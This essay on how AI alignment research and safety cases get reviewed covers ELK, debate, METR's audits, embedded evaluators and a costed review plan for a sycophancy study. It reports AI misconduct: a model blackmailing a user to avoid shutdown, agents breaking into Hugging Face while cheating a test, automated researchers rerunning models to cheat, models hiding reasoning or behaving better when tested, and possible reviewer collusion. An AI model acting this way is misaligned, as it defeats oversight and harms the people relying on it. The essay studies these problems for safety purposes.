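| A break that everyone recognizes | Yes, if the team fixes the measure first | Sometimes, when an explanation makes a prediction | Yes, for a proof or a precise claim | Seldom for the whole argument |
| A cheap test | Yes on small models, no on the largest | Usually | Yes, since a counterexample needs no equipment | Only for some claims |
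| Work that divides into parts | Yes | Partly, since the parts of a model interact | Yes, once someone has outlined the proof | Yes, but one false assumption can undermine several parts |
| A stable specification | For the length of the experiment | No, since researchers disagree about what counts as an explanation | Not while the definitions are still changing | No, since the model and its uses keep changing |
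| Independent critics | Yes, if the team shares its code and models | Yes for public models | Yes, though few people have the background | Only if the company lets them in |
| An accountable decision maker | Yes, whoever pays for the run | Seldom needed | Seldom needed | Yes, but usually the company that wants to deploy |

Training experiments meet the most conditions, but researchers don't always take advantage of that. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 report by the UK's AI Security Institute on tests for scheming, where an AI covertly works against its developers. The institute criticized many of these tests for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions. In one well-known Anthropic experiment, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair unless he cancelled his plan to shut it down. The researchers had repeatedly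 tried to make a model do this.

They replied that such experiments show what a model is capable of. That fairly defends the claim that a model can resort to blackmail, since one example is enough. To show that the threat of a shutdown causes blackmail, researchers also need a comparison in which nobody plans a shutdown. A reviewer who reads the experimental plan in advance can ask for this comparison.

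Interpretability researchers have a check that takes equally little effort. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues examined methods that highlight the parts of an image on which a classifier supposedly relies. They randomized the classifier's learned weights and ran the methods again. Some methods produced much the same pictures as before, so those pictures could not have explained what the classifier had learned.

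### Proposing an algorithm and breaking it

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), does theory by alternating between two roles. He proposes an algorithm for training an AI safely, then tries to describe a case in which it would produce a dangerous model. If he finds one, he changes or drops the algorithm and starts again.

ARC used this method on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows when people can't check. Suppose an AI guards a diamond while the diamond's owners watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens. The AI may know the diamond is gone, but the owners see nothing wrong.

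One proposal is to train the AI on questions whose answers people already know. This fails if the AI learns to say what a person watching the camera would believe, because it would answer every training question correctly and then wrongly report that the diamond is safe. The next proposal might be to prefer the simplest model that gets the training questions right, hoping that honesty is simpler than imitation. But if the AI represents the world very differently from people, translating its knowledge into human terms could be more complicated than imitating a person.

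In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC says it could describe such a case for every training strategy it had thought of, and that these situations may or may not come up in practice. A counterexample therefore counts even if it is unlikely, which makes it easy to recognize when a strategy fails. Dropping a strategy by mistake also does little harm, because the theorist loses only an idea on paper and can return to it. The same standard would suit a team choosing safeguards for next month's release much less well, because the team might reject the best method available over a far-fetched case.

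ARC opened the problem to outsiders in January and February 2022. It evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded $70,000 to eight of them, according to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. By the end, ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. That is about $1,400 per proposal, not counting the time ARC spent reading them.

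In the first-round announcement, ARC also promised to publish summaries of the proposals with "associated counterexamples", so a proposal could be worth paying for even if ARC could break it. This is a sensible way to reward work that will probably fail. But the contest did not produce a solution. ARC also chose the problem, broke the proposals and picked the winners itself, without the many rival attackers NIST had to find what it had missed.

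### How an objection reshaped debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate. Two systems argue for different answers to a question, and a person judges which was more honest and useful. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one, so the judge would only have to follow the argument down to one disputed step. In a small experiment, a judging program that saw six pixels of each handwritten digit recognized 59.4% of digits when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two debaters chose them.

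In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described a way for a dishonest debater to win, which they called an obfuscated argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) explains it with an example, credited to Barnes, about whether a number is prime.

Suppose the number has several hundred digits and is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that it isn't prime without finding its factors. The dishonest debater still claims that it is prime, and divides the claim into a thousand smaller ones: there is no factor in the first range of numbers, none in the second, and so on up to the square root. One of these claims is false, but neither debater can find out which, because that would mean factoring the number. The honest debater has to challenge one range, and has about a one in a thousand chance of picking the one that contains a factor.

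The honest debater is in a worse position than Nick Katz, who could show Andrew Wiles the step he doubted. The debater knows that a step is faulty but can't say which one, so a judge who asks for a specific objection will side with the dishonest debater.

In the 2025 paper, the second debater, called the estimator, gives a probability that each claim is true instead of choosing one to challenge. In the example, an honest estimator could give every range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. With a thousand ranges, that adds up to one expected false claim, so the estimator can accept each claim as very likely and still deny that the number is prime. The first debater, the prover, would have to show that one of the estimates is wrong, which it can't do because it can't tell the ranges apart either. If the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the estimator's probability is off by at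 most 1/*q*², where *q* is the number of claims, or one in a million for a thousand claims.

The proof requires stable arguments, whose conclusions survive small errors in the probabilities, but an honest system might have only a fragile argument for a true answer. A theorem about idealized debaters also doesn't establish that trained models will debate well or that people will judge them well. Still, each objection was precise enough for researchers to know what to build next. The 2020 objection took more than four years to answer, and nobody had to stop working on debate in the meantime.

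### What METR changed in a company's safety argument

Reviewing a safety case is harder, because the company making the case holds most of the evidence. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic asked METR, an AI testing organization, to review the argument.

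METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the review process in unusual detail. METR began on 20 August and published on 28 October. It saw the unredacted report, an internal review by another Anthropic team, and samples of test data. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that its assessment would depend on.

One of those assumptions concerned the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. If training penalizes a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to hide them rather than give them up. Anthropic first answered that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked in writing for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

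An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor. We can't tell from these totals exactly how many issues Anthropic fixed, because some in the final version were new. METR reserved a third label, "critical", for objections likely to change the report's main conclusion. It found none and agreed that the risk was low. Much like the Internet Engineering Task Force's rules on blocking, the labels showed the author which objections would matter most.

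METR also had to trust much of what Anthropic told it. It wanted to check the company's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen those answers, but managed to interview only one. It could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into each model. Anthropic had a right to review the text before publication, though it made no changes. Because the models were already in use, METR's findings could improve the argument for deploying them but could not delay their release.

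METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and described how its two reviews differed. Reviewing successive versions gives authors time to fix problems and lets readers compare the versions to see what the criticism changed.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test of hacking skills. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that examining the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests AI models for scheming, wants evaluators to work inside AI companies and see what employees see. NASA places its reviews before each commitment for a similar reason.

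On 12 September Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, promised to bring in such evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Six days later, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that evaluators keep full editorial control and have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, with which it already ran a joint business group (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

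The companies and the evaluators then negotiated over publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

Two sets of terms have since become public. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports on METR's arrangement, which Anthropic announced on 15 October. OpenAI named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives some of Apollo's terms, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) gives others.

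| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for categories such as customer data and model architecture | Limited to what four research questions need, and OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or commercial reasons |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI approves staff in advance |
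| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can redact preset categories, and METR can say publicly if it redacts too much | Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work |

Apollo evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and is not on the approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told the station that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of what Altman promised, and the published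 terms support both views.

Employees also need to feel safe talking to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, colleagues who believe the two may not voice their own doubts.

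By early December the pledges had produced contracts and desks, but few findings. Apollo's four-month project will run into 2027. Shorter and narrower projects have already found faults. METR lists two, at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in October, in which reviewers spent three weeks attacking the systems the company uses to monitor its own AI agents and found new vulnerabilities. An attack on a monitor meets most of the conditions in the first table, because everyone can see whether the monitor missed something.

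OpenAI also wants time to fix the problems an assessor finds before the findings are published, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That is reasonable if the period has a fixed end. The designers of the HAWK signature scheme had weeks to check the attack on it before the attack became public.

Redaction is harder to reconcile with review. METR could publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the details would give others a roadmap for going faster. His reason is plausible, but the redactions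 mean readers have to trust METR, as they once had to trust Anthropic. A second organization with the same access could check METR's interpretation of the evidence without making that evidence public.

### AI systems as researchers and critics

When there are too few people to review everything, companies may use AI for part of the review. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they gave a large part of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

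In November, METR tested public models on similar work, including some tasks that require judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Many objections in alignment research are arguments of roughly this kind, so these results are a reason not to let a model decide which objections deserve an answer.

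Kirgis and colleagues had reported a similar finding in July in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Their agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. Two cases are too few to settle much. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* is more encouraging, but it deals with ten failures that existing tools can measure.

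AI critics are most useful when someone can check their objections with little effort. That was the case in cryptography, where an AI found an attack on HAWK and a program could confirm it. Suppose an AI raises 200 objections to a training method and five are right. If a researcher needs an hour to judge each objection, finding each real fault takes 40 hours on average. If the AI must attach a program that makes the failure happen, a computer can discard most of the wrong objections overnight.

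An AI reviewer may share blind spots with the AI whose work it checks, as in code review. If both learned to scheme, the reviewer might even let a fault through on purpose. A team should therefore use reviewers from different developers and plant faults to test them.

### When the system can recognize a test

A bridge carries a test load as it would any other load, but an AI model may detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than usual. Suppose one model in ten has dangerous goals, and a test catches 80% of those while passing every safe model. A model that passes then has about a 2% chance of being dangerous. If dangerous models recognize the test three times in four and behave well when they do, the test catches only 20% of them, and the chance after a pass rises to about 8%. Repeating the test may not help, because the models will probably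 recognize it again from the same cues.

In its 2025 review, METR thought Anthropic had overstated how well it could rule this out. Claude Opus 4 might have learned during training to recognize a test without writing down its reasoning, in which case searching its chain of thought would find nothing. METR still considered the risk low, because of experience with earlier models and Claude Opus 4's limited abilities. The second reason will weaken as models become more capable.

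Researchers can measure part of the problem by checking whether a model can tell tests from real use, as METR recommended. They can also train a model to misbehave and see whether auditors notice, much like the planted fault in a registered report. Anthropic had done this, but METR pointed out that the planted behaviours were broad, common and easy to trigger. Catching them is weak evidence that auditors would catch subtler ones.

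Even an honest test result may not carry over to other settings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the test's specific settings. NASA asks its projects to test a spacecraft as they will fly it. A company can't do that with a general-purpose model, because it doesn't know everything that people will ask the model to do.

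### The case for letting critics stop the work

Much of the advice from other fields is about keeping critics from blocking sound work, but at AI companies critics arguably have too little power to stop unsound work. The outside reviewers described here could mostly just advise, often only after the fact. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November and concerned models from 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, in which case the warning came nearly four months late.

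The stakes also favour giving someone the power to stop a release. Releasing a system that escapes human control would do far more than seven times as much harm as a sound release does good, which was the threshold in the previous section's example. Engineers improved bridges and space shuttles partly by studying the ones that failed, but people might not survive the first failure of a very capable AI. A company that profits from a release is also badly placed to judge alone whether its own safety argument is good enough.

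However, a critic who can block work because it "might be dangerous" can block anything. Stopping safety research also does harm, since people will keep using existing safeguards. A company that stops may also be overtaken by one that doesn't. These are strong objections to a veto over ideas, theory and small experiments, where mistakes are easy to undo. They are weaker objections to a veto over the few steps that are hard to reverse, such as continuing a very large training run, giving a model wide access to a company's systems, or releasing it.

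A safety case could provide the written criteria that such a veto needs. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and evaluators try to verify or falsify them. In 2025 METR asked Anthropic to spell out which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence turned out to be wrong. A company could combine the two by marking its critical claims before a training run and agreeing to pause if the evaluators refute one. The evaluators could then pause the run only by refuting one of those claims, and the company could not drop any that became inconvenient.

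The agreement would still depend on the company's goodwill, because the company can dismiss the evaluators it invites, whereas the designer of a British bridge can't dismiss the road authority that approves it. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that Amodei has published a second essay on what AI legislation should include. A law could give a public body the power to enforce a pause, but that body would need people who understand the evidence, and the companies and evaluators are already competing to hire them.

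## A review plan for one alignment project, with numbers

This plan is for an invented project. Four researchers have 26 weeks, or 104 person-weeks, to test whether a training method reduces sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with users' mistakes. They set aside 8 person-weeks for review, about 8% of the total, or 320 hours at 40 hours a week.

No study shows that 8% is the right share, but Sadowski and colleagues found that Google's developers reviewed code for an average of 3.2 hours a week, which is 8% of a 40-hour week. At that rate, the four researchers would spend 333 hours on code review alone. They would have time for other kinds of review only if they limited code review to changes that could alter a result.

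### The calendar and the rules

The manager who pays for the main training runs is the decision authority and doesn't work on the project.

| Step | Who reviews | What they may object to | What blocks | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder board, week 1 | Four colleagues from other teams | Anything, including whether the project is worth doing | Nothing | The team |
| Design review, week 4 | Three specialists from outside the team | Measures, comparisons, sample sizes and success criteria | A fault that would make the results impossible to interpret | The manager |
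| Small reviews, weeks 3 to 22 | One teammate | One change to the code, data or analysis | An error that could alter a reported result | The reviewer, or the project lead if author and reviewer disagree |
| Open attack, weeks 18 to 20 | Six outsiders | The draft claims and the evidence for them | A failure that others can reproduce and that contradicts a claim | The manager |
| Written dispositions, by week 22 | Everyone who objected | Whether the answer deals with the objection | A missing answer | The manager |

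The main training runs start only after the manager accepts the plan in week 4. The team then freezes the plan's text, including the number of runs, and gives a colleague a set of test questions to keep hidden until the end. The number of runs is fixed because people can try the same model again in the hope of a luckier score without thinking of it as cheating. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* reports that AI researchers did this in 26 of the 39 attempts to cheat that a monitor caught, even though they had to write up each method before seeing any results.

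Teammates answer small reviews within one working day, the limit in Google's *Speed of Code Reviews*. The limit applies to each response, so a review that needs several rounds can take longer. Google tells reviewers to wait for a break in their own work before reviewing, and a busy reviewer can say when they will get to it or suggest someone else. With about five changes a week among four people, each person reviews little more than one a week, so reviews should seldom pile up.

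In week 4, the team announces the dates of the open attack so that outsiders can keep time free. In week 18, it gives them the trained models, the code and the draft claims. An attacker can stop the team from publishing a claim as worded, but can't demand a different project.

### Where the hours go

| Step | Time | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Murder board | Eight people for 2 hours, 4 hours of reading and 4 hours to write up the objections | 24 |
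| Design review | Three reviewers reading for 8 hours each, a 3-hour meeting of eight people and 24 hours for the team's answers | 72 |
| Small reviews | 100 changes at 1 hour each, counting both author and reviewer | 100 |
| Open attack | Six attackers for 10 hours each and 24 hours of preparation and help from the team | 84 |
| Dispositions | 36 objections at 1 hour each and 4 hours for the manager to read the answers | 40 |
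| Total | | 320 |

The budget includes outsiders' hours because the team will owe them the same amount of time on their projects. At $150 an hour, the rate paid to human researchers in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the reviews would cost $48,000. The time to run tests and fix faults comes out of the other 96 person-weeks, so the team should leave some of them unscheduled.

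### An objection in week 3

The draft plan measures sycophancy by asking a model factual questions. When the model answers correctly, a simulated user says the answer is wrong, and the researchers count how often the model switches to a wrong answer. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a similar measure. In week 3, one of the specialists reading the plan objects that the measure rewards disagreement, not accuracy.

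The team can check this in an hour by scoring a dummy program that always repeats its first answer. The program gets a perfect score, so the measure can't distinguish an accurate model from one that never changes its answer. But this doesn't show that the training method would produce a model that never changes its answer.

Published experiments suggest it could. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained a small model only to resist persuasion. It then kept correct answers 55% of the time, up from 27%, but accepted valid corrections only 19% of the time, down from 59%. On a test with equal numbers of both cases, its accuracy fell from 43% to 37%.

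In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four models on four sets of questions, measuring separately how often each model gave in to pressure and how often it corrected its mistakes when shown evidence. In the worst case, training a model to resist pressure made it give in 32.9 percentage points less often but also correct its mistakes about 50 points less often. On another set of questions, the same model improved on both measures. Training reduced giving in for 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, and the researchers counted a trade-off in nine of those 12, though some of the losses were small.

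The team therefore accepts the objection and adds questions that the model first gets wrong, followed by evidence for the right answer. It also balances the training data, as *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) did by including equal numbers of users with correct and mistaken opinions. Balanced data may not be enough, because Ma and colleagues still found trade-offs when they trained models on both behaviours together. The new success criteria therefore cover each behaviour separately. The model must give in at least 15 points less often, and the data must rule out a fall of more than 5 points in how often it corrects itself.

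The second criterion needs a large sample. Suppose a model corrects 60% of its mistakes when shown evidence. With *n* such questions before training and *n* after, the margin of error for the change is about 1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ *n*). With 200 questions, the margin is 9.6 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a 5-point fall. The team needs about 1,500 questions to have an 80% chance of passing if the method does no harm.

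*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* tested each general ability with 200 to 300 questions, so its check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. Instruction following fell in all ten main runs, by as much as 12 points, but every run passed the check.

### The same objection in week 19

During the open attack, an outsider who hasn't read the record makes the same objection. The project lead sends the outsider a link to the answer from week 3 and asks whether it misses anything. If the outsider has nothing to add, the objection stays closed.

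Suppose instead that the attacker points out that the team always presented evidence as a reference note, when real users would state it themselves. This objection is new, and it is a good one because all four models tested by Ma and colleagues corrected themselves less often when the same note appeared as the user's own claim. In one model, the average correction rate fell from 60.7% to 53.9%. The lead reopens the objection, and the team retests the finished models with the evidence in the user's words. If the models do badly, the team limits its claim to evidence from documents.

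| When someone raises the objection | What the team does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Week 3 | Adds questions and balances the training data | 1 person-week |
| Week 19, with nothing new | Sends the earlier answer | 15 minutes |
| Week 19, with a new point | Tests the finished models again | 3 person-days |
| Week 19, if nobody raised it earlier | Adds questions, tests the models and perhaps repeats the main runs | 1 person-week, or 21 if the models are stubborn |

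If the nine trade-offs in 12 are a fair guide, there is a 75% chance that the models are stubborn, and first hearing the objection in week 19 would add an expected 16 person-weeks of work (1 + 0.75 × 20). They are only a rough guide, because Ma and colleagues used small models and other training methods. Repeating the runs would take all four researchers five of their seven remaining weeks. The manager might sensibly report instead that the method makes models resist pressure but also makes them harder to correct. That would be a useful finding, but the team would have lost its chance to fix the method.

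Other attackers might raise objections that the team accepts or defers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses separate tests for changing an answer under pressure, agreeing with a user's opinions and protecting a user's self-image. The team tests only factual answers, so if an attacker objects to the broad word "sycophancy" in a draft claim, the team can accept the objection and narrow the wording. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that counting changed answers doesn't separate how strongly a user's claim influences a model from how firmly the model held its answer. The team can't separate these by week 22, so it defers the objection, says so in the paper and names someone to look into it.

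### Measures that reveal trouble

NASA (2024) lists required and recommended "leading indicators" for its projects, figures meant to give early warning of trouble. A small team can keep a few in a spreadsheet. The table gives invented results for three versions of this project at week 22, except for the last row, which the team fills in later.

| Measure | Working review | Stalling | Empty approval |
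|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait for a small review | 5 hours | 3 days | 10 minutes |
| Objections with a test | 24 of 36 | 12 of 60 | 0 of 4 |
| Objections closed | 36 of 36 | 24 of 60 | 4 of 4 |
| Changes to the plan, data or claims because of review | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| Serious faults found after closure | 1 | Too early to say | 5 |

Review is stalling the work when waits are long and open objections keep piling up, but few of them lead to a change. The manager can then give each objector a week to propose a test or name the doubtful step. After that, unless the objection meets the written rule for blocking, the team records it as deferred and carries on.

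Quick reviews that close everything and change nothing suggest that reviewers are approving without scrutiny, especially if faults turn up later. The plan might also have been very good, so the manager should check before blaming the reviewers. Planting errors in the small changes would show whether anyone reads them. A lack of comments on a small change proves little, because most changes at Google get none beyond the approval. It would be more suspicious if three specialists each spent a day reading the whole plan and found nothing to question.

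The median wait can be short even when a minority of reviews are very slow, so the team should also record the 75th percentile of review times, which a quarter of reviews reach or exceed. Meta found that its engineers were less satisfied when this figure was high. At Google, about 70% of changes sent out during the week went into the shared code within 24 hours.

The share of objections that come with a test makes a poor target, because reviewers could increase it by keeping vague doubts to themselves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which managers discounted such doubts. Before an update to ChatGPT in April 2025, some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The launch process included no test for sycophancy, other tests gave good results, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. OpenAI launched the update,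 then began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company promised to block future launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the only evidence is a proxy measure or testers' judgement.

In the hypothetical project, a vague doubt doesn't block publication by itself, but a researcher tries to turn it into a test, and the manager must answer it in writing. For a product with many users, OpenAI's stricter rule makes more sense.

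### Changes for a theory project

Suppose the four researchers instead want to prove that a training method can't reward a model for agreeing with a user's mistake. They can still settle some objections quickly, without running an experiment. If their definition of success counts every disagreement with the user as success, a reviewer can show that it fails by describing a model that always disagrees. But no experiment or counterexample will settle whether an assumption is realistic or whether the definition captures what people mean by sycophancy.

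The team therefore uses the design review in week 4 to fix the definitions, the permitted assumptions and what would count as a counterexample. Theorists often learn halfway through that a definition is wrong, so the plan has a second review in week 12. Whenever the team changes a definition, it reopens any objection whose answer relied on the old one.

The 320 hours would also go to different work:

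- The murder board still takes 24 hours, and the dispositions 40.
- The two design reviews take 40 hours each.
- Small reviews of individual steps in the proof take 40 hours.
- A seminar takes 72 hours. Five people meet six times for two hours, with 12 hours of preparation, and someone other than the author explains the proof.
- The open attack takes 64 hours, which attackers spend looking for counterexamples and unjustified steps.

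No expensive run depends on the manager's approval, so the authors can make most decisions themselves. A reviewer's objection should still block publication if it identifies a step the authors can't justify, because they can't then call the result proved. If the authors and a critic disagree about an assumption, the authors state it beside the theorem and the paper includes a paragraph by the critic explaining the doubt.

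In its monthly figures, the team reports the share of objections that name a step, an assumption or a counterexample, instead of the share that come with a test. Review is probably stalling the work if the definitions keep changing and the same objection returns each time. If everyone approves the proof but only its author can explain the main step, the approval is probably empty.
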